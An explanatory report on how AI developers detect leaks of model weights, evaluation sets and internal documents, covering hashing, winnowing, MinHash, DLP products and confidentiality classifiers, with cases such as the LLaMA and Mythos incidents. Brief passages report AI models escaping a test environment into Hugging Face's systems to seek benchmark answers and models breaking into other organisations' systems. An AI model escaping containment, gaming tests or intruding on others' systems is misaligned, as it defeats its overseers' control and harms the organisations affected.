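# Detecting leaks of model weights, evaluation data and internal documents from AI developers

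## What AI developers try to keep secret, and how it gets out

Leak detection is the part of information security concerned with noticing when proprietary material has reached people who aren't allowed to have it. At companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, a leak can begin with an accident, an employee or a thief. The material can be a file of several terabytes or a single sentence repeated in conversation. Most tools for catching leaks are older than these companies and look for something fixed, such as a known file, a known paragraph or a customer's card number. Many of them have trouble with the output of language models because the text is newly generated.

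### Four kinds of material

A developer's most expensive asset is its model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND estimates at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text.

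A thief can also get around the developer's safeguards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls safeguards "effectively meaningless" once a user has the weights, because the user can remove them. How much harm follows depends on what the model can do. Many developers release weights deliberately, and more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in July 2026 that openly released weights help defenders find and fix flaws. But if a developer has decided to withhold a model, whether because it is dangerous or just because it was costly, a leak permanently takes away that choice.

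Weights are at least easy to recognise, because an unaltered copy matches the original bit for bit and the file is huge. RAND expects the size of the leading models to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

Evaluation sets are the questions, tasks and answers that developers use to test a model. They are short, fixed texts, so a verbatim copy is easy to spot, though a translated or reworded one is harder. If the questions end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory, and the developer no longer knows what the model can do, including whether it can do something dangerous. Models themselves might also look for the answers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Monroy (2026), in *How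 Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, says they were looking for the answers to a benchmark.

Developers also try to keep internal documents secret. A safety report that lists ways around a model's safeguards is useful to anyone who wants to get around them, and a research memo can save a competitor months. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, give a sense of how valuable such know-how is: between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. They consider know-how much harder to contain than weights, because it sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can escape through a conversation or a visible screen. Staff also routinely edit, excerpt and summarise documents, and a summary can reveal everything important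 in the original without repeating a sentence of it.

Developers also try to protect model outputs, the text a model writes in reply to a request. A single reply is rarely secret, since customers pay to receive replies. In bulk, replies are valuable because a competitor can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of having extracted "billions of tokens" from American models in this way since 2024. An output can also contain other secrets, for instance when an employee asks a model to summarise a confidential memo. Outputs have no master copy, because a model usually words its answer differently each time it is asked the same question.

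### Tokens and sampling

The reason lies in how a language model writes. It reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; RAND's rule of thumb is four tokens for every three words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

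`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)`

Here `z_i` is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and `T` is the temperature, a setting that controls how often lower-scoring tokens are chosen. In a step called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Suppose only three tokens can follow "The meeting was": "short" with a score of 2, "long" with 1 and "odd" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At a temperature of 0.5, they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token is chosen almost every time, and the model gives nearly the same answer on every run.

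At ordinary temperatures, differences between runs accumulate quickly. If the model has an 80% chance at each step of picking the same token as last time (an illustrative figure), the chance that a second run reproduces a 100-token answer, around 75 words, is 0.8 to the power of 100, or about two in ten billion. In practice, a single changed token also shifts the probabilities of all the tokens after it, so the two texts diverge further.

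The draws are not truly random, though, because a program generates them from a starting value called a seed. Someone who has the weights, prompt, settings and seed can therefore repeat a run, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Some defences rely on the developer being able to do this when an outsider who has only the text cannot.

### When a leak comes to light, and what the outsider has got

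A developer can detect a leak as the material leaves. Software on its network scans outgoing messages or counts the bytes going to an address, and can still stop the transfer. Detection can prevent a leak only at this stage, but this is also when it is hardest, because the software must assess a huge volume of ordinary traffic within seconds.

If nobody stops the transfer, a copy may later appear on a forum, on a file-sharing site or inside a rival's product. The developer can then recognise it and ask the host to remove it, but everyone who downloaded it still has it. The developer then has to trace the copy to the person, account or model it came from. An investigator can spend weeks tracing a single file, so slow and expensive methods become practical.

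What the outsider obtains matters as much as when they obtain it. Most customers use the strongest models as a hosted service, sending requests to a model that runs on servers the developer controls and getting text back. Someone who gains unauthorized access to such a service can do damage, but the developer can still log or refuse each request, or close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model without those servers. For this reason, RAND treats the two problems separately and limits its study of weight security to theft, copying and mimicry of the weights.

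### Three cases

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It let researchers download the weights, approving applicants case by case, rather than hosting the models itself. In early March somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, and copies spread over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass a file directly to one another. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, the largest model fills about 130 gigabytes, roughly ten million times the size of a 2,000-word memo. Its size didn't protect it, because Meta had approved people to download the whole file.

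The leak came after an authorised transfer, in which Meta gave outsiders complete copies and relied on them to keep the files private. The leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg of "seemingly minimal protections" and asked how many researchers he had given access and what technical safeguards had accompanied the files. The leak was easy to notice because it was posted publicly. Meta did not deny it when asked for Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and it sent takedown requests, including one for a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub that then went offline. Such takedowns slow the spread but do not remove copies on private disks.

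Three years later, Anthropic left unpublished files publicly accessible. It prepared its web pages in an external content management system that made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and nobody had marked some of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were in a store that anyone with some technical knowledge could query without logging in. Many were old banners and logos, but others described an unreleased model and an invitation-only retreat for chief executives. According to Quartz, Nolan, a reporter at Fortune, found the files herself. Two outside security researchers assessed them at the magazine's request. Anthropic closed off the store after Fortune alerted it. The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that the files were early drafts that did not involve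 its AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

A filter on outgoing e-mail would probably not have caught this leak. Staff stored the drafts in the correct system, but the server's default settings allowed it to send them to strangers who requested them.

The drafts also show that a small edit can make a file comparison fail. Two versions of the same announcement differed only in the model's name, "Mythos" in one and "Capybara" in the other, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Even the subtitle of the "Capybara" version still read "Claude Mythos". A test for identical files would not match the two, although any reader would see that they are the same document. Within days, Anthropic also accidentally included about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code in a release of the product, Fortune (2026) reported.

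The model in the drafts became Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which broke the story on 21 April, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and have used the model regularly since. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes how the group reportedly guessed the model's location by combining that member's credentials with details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders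 gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* puts the amount of data allegedly taken from Mercor at around four terabytes.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at a vendor with credentials. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thinks a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of employees at the partner companies probably had legitimate access.

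Monitoring would also have had little to catch, because the group reportedly stuck to harmless jobs, such as building websites, to avoid standing out. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests, but does not prove, that the company first heard about it from journalists. By then two weeks had passed, and the group reportedly still had access. The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes the users as "leaking" the model, but the reporting describes use of a hosted service and no copying of weights. Anthropic can therefore shut the account, a remedy that Meta lacked in 2023.

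### Recall, precision and the base rate

Outsiders brought all three cases to public notice. The obvious remedy is software that checks everything leaving the developer's systems and raises an alarm automatically. Three measures describe how well such a detector works. Recall is the share of real leaks that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real leaks, and it matters most to the people who have to read the alarms.

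Take a company whose staff and systems send one million messages a day, ten of which leak something. Its detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. On an average day it produces the following:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real leaks | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |

That makes about ten true alarms among ten thousand false ones, a precision of roughly 0.1%. At five minutes per alarm, the company needs more than a hundred people working eight-hour days to read them all. Each of them will see a real leak only about once every ten days, so they stop looking carefully.

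The trouble comes from the base rate, meaning the share of all messages that really are leaks. With base rate π, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

`precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))`

When π is one in a hundred thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Better recall barely helps, because a detector that caught all ten leaks would still raise the same ten thousand false alarms. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate has to fall from 1% to about 0.001%, a thousand times lower.

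Base rates can be just as low in real searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The search was not for leaks, but the arithmetic is similar. A first pass that took little computation flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Two passes are a sensible way to handle a low base rate, provided that the second is automated and no message is held until it finishes. Recall is harder to measure, because the number of missed cases is unknown. An earlier and narrower search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found only three of the four incidents.

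A false-positive rate of one in a hundred thousand is hard to achieve with software that judges what a message is about, but easy with software that only checks whether a file is identical to one on a list. The second kind compares short codes computed from the files' contents (hashes), and two different files practically never produce the same code. This method works only if someone already has the original and the copy has not changed.

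## Matching copies of fixed files and texts

A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, called a digest or hash. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies several such functions, including SHA-256, which produces 256-bit digests. These functions are considered secure because nobody can feasibly work back from a digest to the file, or find two different files with the same digest.

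### Looking up a whole file

Exact matching has three steps. The software first normalises the content by removing differences that don't matter. It might convert a text to lower case and strip out spaces and punctuation, but it leaves a weight file unchanged. It then computes the hash of the result and finally looks up that hash in a list of the hashes of protected files. A lookup takes about as long with a million hashes in the list as with ten.

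SHA-256 has 2^256 possible digests, or about 10^77. If a company checks a million files a day against a list of a million digests, it makes 10^12 comparisons a day, and the chance that any of them matches by accident is about 1 in 10^65. The company can also share the list with a file-sharing site without revealing the files' contents.

But even the smallest change to a file produces an unrelated digest. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Every bit of the input affects the whole digest, so changing one byte flips about half of the 256 bits. Normalising both words to lower case would make their digests match, but normalising would not have helped with the two drafts of Anthropic's announcement, which differed in the model's name.

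### Single entries in a table

A whole-file hash also can't detect a single row copied from a customer database. Many companies run data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects stored or outgoing content and flags or blocks protected material. One of its techniques, exact data matching, hashes each table entry separately.

Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* explains how Purview, the company's data protection suite, checks messages against a table of known records. One row of the sample table holds the social security number 987-65-4320, the name Isaiah Langer and a date of birth. The software scans a message for anything formatted like a social security number, hashes what it finds and checks whether the table contains that hash. If it does, the software looks for the name and date of birth within a set distance of the number. The more of these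 it finds, the higher the confidence it assigns to the match. An AI developer could register customer accounts or access keys in the same way.

Nine digits allow only a billion numbers, so a thief with plain hashes could hash every candidate and compare the results to recover the original table. Microsoft's tool therefore adds a random value, called a salt, to the entries before hashing them, which blocks this attack as long as the salt stays secret. Microsoft also recommends hashing the table on one computer and uploading the hashes from another, so that the readable table is never on a computer connected to the internet.

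Differences in formatting can prevent a match. If the table stores a number with hyphens and an employee types it without them, the hashes differ. Netskope's *Create a DLP Exact Match Hash from a Virtual Appliance* tells customers to normalise their columns before hashing, and Purview has a setting that ignores separators and capital letters.

Short or common entries can also match by coincidence. A first name appears in thousands of harmless e-mails, but a first name, surname and date of birth from the same row rarely appear together. For staff computers, Forcepoint's *Fingerprint classifiers* therefore sets a higher threshold for rules that check fewer columns. A rule that checks one column needs at least five matches to raise an alarm, a rule with two should need three, and a rule with three or more needs only one.

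Exact data matching flags only values that are in the uploaded table, as Microsoft notes, so it raises far fewer false alarms than a rule that flags every nine-digit number in the right format.

### Fingerprinting a document

People edit and excerpt memos and reports, so software needs hashes of many short passages to recognise a partial copy. Together, these hashes form a document fingerprint. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a method for choosing the hashes. Aiken's plagiarism-detection service, MOSS, also uses this method.

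The software normalises the text and cuts it into every possible run of *k* consecutive characters, called a k-gram. Their example is the lyric "A do run run run, a do run run", which becomes "adorunrunrunadorunrun". With *k* = 5, the k-grams are "adoru", "dorun", "orunr" and so on, 17 in all. Neighbouring k-grams overlap in all but one character, and a rolling hash exploits this. It treats the characters *c* as digits of a number in some base *b*:

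`H(c_1 … c_k) = c_1·b^(k−1) + c_2·b^(k−2) + … + c_k`

To move one character along, the software removes the first digit, shifts the rest up one place and adds the new digit:

`H(c_2 … c_(k+1)) = (H(c_1 … c_k) − c_1·b^(k−1))·b + c_(k+1)`

For the digits 31415 in base 10 with *k* = 3, the first value is 314 and the second is (314 − 300) × 10 + 1 = 141. In practice the software keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large number, so every hash fits into 64 bits. For passages of 50 characters, Schleimer and colleagues found that computing each hash from scratch made the whole process take more than four times as long.

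Storing every hash would take more space than the documents themselves, so the software keeps only some of them, and it has to select the same ones in the original and in the copy. Keeping every tenth hash fails as soon as somebody inserts one character at the start, because all the positions shift. An older method keeps the hashes divisible by some number *p*. Position then makes no difference, but a passage may contain no such hash. In a test on 500,000 web pages with *p* = 50, one stretch of almost 30,000 characters had none, probably because it was very repetitive.

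Winnowing closes these gaps. The software slides a window over the sequence of hashes, *w* hashes wide, and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. Suppose the 17 hashes of the lyric are:

`61 35 52 23 90 47 23 90 12 84 70 29 61 35 52 23 90`

With *w* = 4, the first window holds 61, 35, 52 and 23, so the software keeps 23. It selects the same 23 in the next two windows, without storing it again. The fourth window holds 23, 90, 47 and another 23, and the software keeps the one on the right. By the end it has kept five hashes: 23, 23, 12, 29 and 23.

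The method comes with a guarantee. A passage of *t* characters contains `t − k + 1` k-grams. If the window has exactly this width,

`w = t − k + 1`

then any passage of *t* characters that two documents share fills at least one whole window in both. The two windows contain the same hashes, so the software picks the same one from each and finds the match. It ignores anything shorter than *k* characters.

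The share of hashes that winnowing keeps follows from a short argument. When the window moves along by one, the old and new positions together cover `w + 1` hashes. The move adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these hashes lies at one end, either because the old minimum has just dropped out or because the newcomer is smaller than all the others. If the hashes behave like random numbers, the probability of this is

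`2 / (w + 1)`

Schleimer and colleagues also prove that any method that chooses hashes using only the contents of a window must keep at least `1.5 / (w + 1)` of them, so little improvement is possible. In their test on web pages, with *k* = 50 and *w* = 100, the software kept 1.986% of nearly two billion hashes, compared with the 1.980% the formula predicted.

If a developer chooses *k* = 50 and *t* = 100, the window is 51 hashes wide and the software keeps 2/52 of the hashes, or about 3.8%. A 2,000-word memo has around 10,000 letters without spaces and punctuation, which gives 9,951 hashes. The software keeps about 383 of them, which take up three kilobytes at eight bytes each. The software will find any copied passage of 100 letters, roughly 20 words, wherever it appears in another document. The older method, keeping the same share of hashes, would miss a given passage of this length 13.5%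 of the time.

An edit now changes only the k-grams that overlap it. Replacing one five-letter word with another changes 54 k-grams and leaves the other 9,897 the same. Winnowing would have matched the "Mythos" and "Capybara" drafts on any stretch of 100 letters that didn't contain the model's name. But rewording every sentence may leave no run of even 50 letters intact.

Guaranteeing that shorter matches are detected takes more storage. With *k* still at 50, lowering *t* to 60 shrinks the window to 11 hashes, and the software has to keep about 17% of all hashes. Lowering *k* produces false alarms, because short runs of text recur by coincidence. In their experience with MOSS, Schleimer and colleagues found a sharp threshold for every type of document. At one value of *k*, nearly all matches were real copying, but a slightly smaller value produced many obvious false positives.

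Some long passages, such as the legal disclaimer at the foot of every company e-mail, also recur for innocent reasons. The software can fingerprint these passages too and ignore matches with them.

### Comparing large collections

A developer might also want to know how similar two whole documents are, for example to find every draft of a confidential report on its own servers, including any that someone has saved in a publicly readable folder. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, gives two measures for this. Let *S(A)* and *S(B)* be the sets of short passages in documents *A* and *B*. Their resemblance, also known as Jaccard similarity, is the number of passages they share divided by the number that occur in either:

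`J(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|`

The containment of *A* in *B* is the share of *A*'s passages that also occur in *B*:

`C(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|`

Broder compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". The first text has three different two-word passages ("a rose", "rose is" and "is a"). The second has the same three and three more, so the resemblance is 3/6, or 50%. The containment of the first text in the second is 100%.

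Resemblance and containment can differ greatly for leaks. Suppose an employee sends out a 500-letter excerpt from the 10,000-letter memo. With *k* = 50, the excerpt has 451 of the memo's 9,951 k-grams, so their resemblance is only 4.5%, which looks like no match, but the containment of the excerpt in the memo is 100%.

Computing either measure for every pair in a large collection takes too long, since 30 million documents make about 450 trillion pairs. MinHash saves time by estimating resemblance from a small sample. The software hashes every passage in a document, puts the hashes in a random order that is the same for all documents, and records which one comes first. The chance that two documents have the same first hash equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because each distinct passage in the two documents combined is equally likely to come first, a property that *Min-Wise Independent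 Permutations* (Broder, Charikar and colleagues, 2000) calls min-wise independence, and the first hashes match exactly when the passage that comes first is in both documents.

One such comparison reveals little, so the software repeats it with many random orders. *Near-duplicates and shingling*, a section of a 2008 textbook, uses 200. If two documents have a similarity of 80%, they agree in about 160 of the 200 comparisons, give or take 11. The software can also sort all documents by these first hashes and examine only the pairs that share at least one. With a related sampling method, Broder and his collaborators grouped more than 30 million web pages by a resemblance of at least 50%. A sample of 300 to 800 bytes per page is enough.

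MinHash finds near-copies of whole documents but misses excerpts, because the few hundred hashes it keeps from a book will rarely include any from one particular paragraph. Winnowing stores more hashes for a longer document and finds both.

### What products can register

Suppliers of DLP software usually call fingerprinting of free text "indexed document matching" to distinguish it from exact data matching. Cisco uses exact data matching to protect tables, such as a list of company credit cards, and indexed document matching to protect unstructured text, such as source code and patent filings. Its tool fingerprints the extracted text rather than the file, so it still works after someone pastes part of a document into a new one.

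A product that offers indexed document matching won't necessarily find inexact copies. Fortinet's *DLP techniques* describes the method as generating a checksum for each document, which, taken literally, would find only identical copies.

| Product | What it registers | Limits | What triggers a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, document fingerprinting | One template per fingerprint, 256 to 204,800 characters | About 100 fingerprints per organisation; no scanning of files over 4 MB | A match of 30% to 90%, or identical text |
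| Cisco, indexed document matching | Free text | 1 GB of text in total | A match of 20%, 60% or 80% |
| Microsoft, exact data matching | Rows of a table | 100 million rows | A main entry, with supporting entries nearby |

A gigabyte holds about 75,000 2,000-word memos, but a hundred fingerprints cover only a small part of what a developer writes. Microsoft designed its version for standard forms. For example, a company uploads a blank patent application, and the software recognises completed ones. Microsoft's *Apply document fingerprinting for templates* advises customers to choose a small number of highly sensitive documents.

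Customers also set the percentages for low, medium and high confidence. In Microsoft's example, a match of 50% counts as low, 70% as medium and 90% as high. A company could block messages with high-confidence matches and only warn the sender about lower-confidence ones. A lower threshold catches more leaks but raises more false alarms, and Microsoft recommends adjusting it regularly after examining real matches. It also advises against requiring identical text in most cases, because saving a document as a PDF or adding a header can prevent a match.

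The percentage is presumably the share of the registered text that appears in the scanned file, since a completed form can contain any amount of additional text. If so, one page copied from a ten-page memo would score about 10%, below even the lowest threshold in the table, and would go undetected.

Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about partial matching. It offers the feature but lists documents that lack some of the original form's text among those the software doesn't detect, so a company that relies on partial matches should test them on its own files. The list also includes password-protected files and files that contain only images, so a screenshot of a memo wouldn't be detected.

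### Hashing model weights

Weight files are valuable, and their hashes are easy to register because the files are fixed and a developer has few of them. Hugging Face already compares file hashes to avoid storing the same upload twice, according to *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025). If a developer supplied the hash of a stolen file, a host could use the same comparison to refuse it. This would have worked on unmodified copies of the LLaMA weights.

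However, *TensorDex* (2026) points out that a file hash covers the whole file, so after a single byte changes, the hash can't show what the file still shares with earlier versions. Storage engineers get around this by hashing smaller pieces. They can use a rolling hash to choose where to cut the file, so that an inserted byte affects only the piece around it, or they can hash each tensor separately. A tensor is a block of numbers, typically one of several in each layer of the model. If somebody retrains only the last few layers, the tensors in the other layers still match.

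Most retraining changes the hashes of a model's tensors, even when it barely changes the weights. Wang and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with three versions that others had fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular purpose. The weights differed only slightly, and many were identical. But a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers contains almost 17 million weights, and changing any one of them changes the tensor's hash. Fine-tuned versions made up 99.6% of the language models that Wang and colleagues counted on Hugging Face in early 2025, so a leaked model is likely to be altered as it circulates too. For this reason, *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) rejects hashes as a way to trace a model's descent and measures similarities between the weights instead.

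Conversion to lower precision, or quantisation, changes even more, and hardly anything in the new file matches the old one byte for byte. People do it to fit a large model onto an ordinary computer. At four bits per weight, the largest LLaMA model shrinks from 130 gigabytes to about 33. One common format divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a small whole number for each weight. Multiplying the two gives roughly the original value. With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 7, which stands for 0.14.

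The developer could also make the four-bit version itself and register that hash, but this is unreliable. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough about how the files were made for someone else to reproduce them exactly. They tried to rebuild the files in four collections from the published details and got no exact match for the main four-bit format.

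After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files on one type of processor and five on another. One setting determines how precisely the software stores each tensor. The other controls whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. This tiny difference can change the scale chosen for a block, and therefore the stored bytes.

Liu and Tsai studied whether users can verify a download. For that purpose, publishers can agree on one rounding setting, which gave identical files on all the machines tested. A thief has no reason to follow that agreement, so to detect a stolen copy the developer would need to register a hash for every plausible combination of settings. Even then, a single further change to the weights would stop all the hashes from matching.

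Encryption defeats all of these matching methods unless the scanner has the key. An encrypted file looks like random bytes, and encrypting the same original with a new key produces a completely different file. A scanner without the key can still measure the file's size.

### Few false alarms, if someone registered the text

Matching unaltered passages easily keeps false positives low enough for monitoring a million messages a day. Suppose each message is as long as the 2,000-word memo and produces 400 fingerprints, and the company has an index of ten million fingerprints, enough for about 26,000 such memos. With 64-bit hashes, two different passages would have the same hash about once every 13 years. Experience with MOSS is consistent with this estimate. When Schleimer and colleagues wrote their paper, it had been running since 1997, and no user had ever reported a false match of this kind.

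Most harmless alarms involve real copies. An employee may send a confidential report to the company's own lawyers, or a customer may quote from a safety document that the developer published last week. The software correctly recognises the text, but a match doesn't show whether someone is allowed to have it. To reduce these alarms, companies exempt particular departments or recipients and remove documents from the index once they are public. Researchers also search for shared passages to find test questions in training data, but a match may only mean that both texts quote the same source.

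A company has to register the protected text before it leaks. Cisco's indexing tool can run in the background and add new documents at regular intervals, but the index will not include memos written since the last run or files in folders the tool was not set to read. A company that forgets to mark its drafts as private, as Anthropic did, may well forget to register them too.

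## Classifying confidential content and tracing internal documents to their source

A company can also look for confidential text that nobody has registered. This requires a classifier, a program that learns from examples what confidential documents tend to contain and then scores each new text.

### From examples to a score

People start by labelling a few thousand old documents as confidential or harmless. The software turns each document into a list of numbers, called features. In the simplest design, a feature is 1 if a particular word occurs in the document and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier multiplies each feature `x_i` by a weight `w_i`, adds a constant `b` and converts the total into a probability:

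`p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ_i w_i·x_i)))`

Training sets the weights. The program computes `p` for a labelled document, compares it with the label `y` (1 for confidential, 0 for harmless) and corrects every weight a little:

`change in w_i = η·(y − p)·x_i`

Here `η` is a small step size. If a confidential memo scores only 0.27 and the step size is 0.1, the weight of every word in the memo rises by 0.073. The corrections roughly cancel for words that are equally common in both kinds of document.

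Suppose training ends with a constant of −3 and weights of 1.5 for "internal", 2 for "unreleased", 1 for "jailbreak" (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) and −2.5 for "et al.", which is typical of published papers. A safety report containing "internal", "unreleased" and "jailbreak" has a total of 1.5, which converts to an 82% probability of being confidential. A published paper containing "unreleased", "jailbreak" and "et al." has a total of −2.5, which converts to 8%. With a threshold of 50%, the software flags the report and lets the paper through. The company picks the threshold by trying several on labelled documents that it kept out of training.

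A classifier that looks only for particular words will miss "not yet launched" if it has learned only "unreleased". Newer classifiers therefore use embeddings. A language model converts the text into hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the classifier applies its weights to those numbers. A reworded memo may still get nearly the same score as the original, even if it escapes fingerprinting because the two share no run of 50 letters.

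### Rules, trained models and written instructions

Keyword rules need no training. An administrator lists patterns, such as the phrase "internal only" or the fixed prefix of an access key, and the software searches for them. The rules are fast, and it is easy to see why one raised an alarm, but they can't distinguish a real key from the dummy key in a tutorial.

A company can also describe in ordinary prose what it considers confidential and have a language model apply that policy to each document. It can then change the policy in minutes without relabelling anything.

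*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compares all these approaches. Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model with 27 billion weights, on about 78,000 labelled samples, more than half of them written by GPT-4. His main test had 1,000 artificial documents in seven categories, including 100 confidential documents and 250 safe ones. Some of the safe documents were designed to be hard to tell from dangerous ones. The commercial models received the categories and instructions in a prompt.

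| Method | Confidential documents labelled correctly | Safe documents wrongly flagged | Time per document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 pattern rules | 0% | 12.8% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 100% | 2.0% | 4.4 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted | 61% | 22.4% | about 13 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 99% | 33.2% | about 6 seconds |
| GPT-5, prompted | 100% | 48.8% | about 24 seconds |
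| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 85% | 63.2% | about 14 seconds |

The GPT-5 run cost $10 per 1,000 documents, so checking a million messages a day would cost $10,000 a day. The fine-tuned model is small enough to run on one well-equipped desktop computer, but at 4.4 seconds per document, the same volume would require about 51 copies running around the clock.

A different set of pattern rules could have scored above zero, because Dobrovolskyi's confidential category includes documents marked "TOP SECRET", which a rule for that phrase would have caught. The rules tested covered things like access keys, card numbers and social security numbers, and apparently none of them targeted confidential prose.

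The fine-tuned model's lead should also be discounted somewhat. Dobrovolskyi tested his own system on documents he had generated himself, in the same categories it had trained on. The commercial models, all from 2025, saw those categories for the first time in the prompt. On a sample of 200 documents that two reviewers independently relabelled, the fine-tuned model's accuracy across all categories was 90.8% after five ambiguous cases were removed, compared with 95.0% on the main test.

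A second test used 500 real documents, none of them confidential, because confidential documents are by definition unpublished. Eighty were cybersecurity publications from NIST, which anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4 misclassified 7.5% of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.8% and GPT-5 11.2%. The fine-tuned model misclassified none, though it had trained on other NIST publications.

A false-positive rate of 2% is still far too high when only ten in a million messages leak anything. A test with 250 safe documents also can't show that a classifier is good enough, because even with no false alarms, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. To show a rate below one in 100,000, a company would need to test about 300,000 safe documents without a false alarm.

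Dobrovolskyi's software also reads only the first 6,000 characters of a document, about half of a 2,000-word memo.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes how a payments company combines pattern rules with a detection model trained for the purpose to check prompts before they go to outside AI providers. Both run on the company's own systems, since sending a document to an outside service for checking would disclose it. Depending on the policy for each use, the software blocks the request, removes the sensitive passages, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the reply. The company uses this to reduce exposure and doesn't treat it as a guarantee against leaks.

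### Why secrecy is hard to learn at an AI developer

Payment data has a recognisable format, but an AI developer's confidential safety report may discuss the same attacks and benchmarks as a public research paper, in the same vocabulary, and the same people may have written both. In the example above, a confidential report that cites other papers also contains "et al.", which lowers its total from 1.5 to −1 and its probability from 82% to 27%, so the classifier misses it.

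More training examples and better embeddings can improve a classifier, but they can't help when secrecy depends on a document's status rather than its text. A developer may keep a safety report confidential until the day it launches a model and then publish the report unchanged. A classifier that uses only the text will give the same answer before and after publication, so it will be wrong at one of those times. Training labels also go out of date. A report correctly labelled confidential last year may now be on the company's website, and training on the old label teaches the classifier to flag public text.

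The classifier needs information that is not in the text: which folder the document is in, who may open it, who is about to receive it and whether the company has already published it. Software can look all of this up for a stored file. A developer could, for example, fingerprint its publications and exempt them from the classifier's alarms. But a paragraph that an employee types into a chat window has no folder or publication record, so the software can use only the wording.

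### Two thefts and what the monitoring recorded

Security software can log who copied what, when, and to where, without judging a document's content. Two court cases show how useful these logs are and how late companies may read them.

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google who worked on the systems in its AI data centres. For about a year from May 2022, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then raised the figure to more than 1,000 in 2025. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026).

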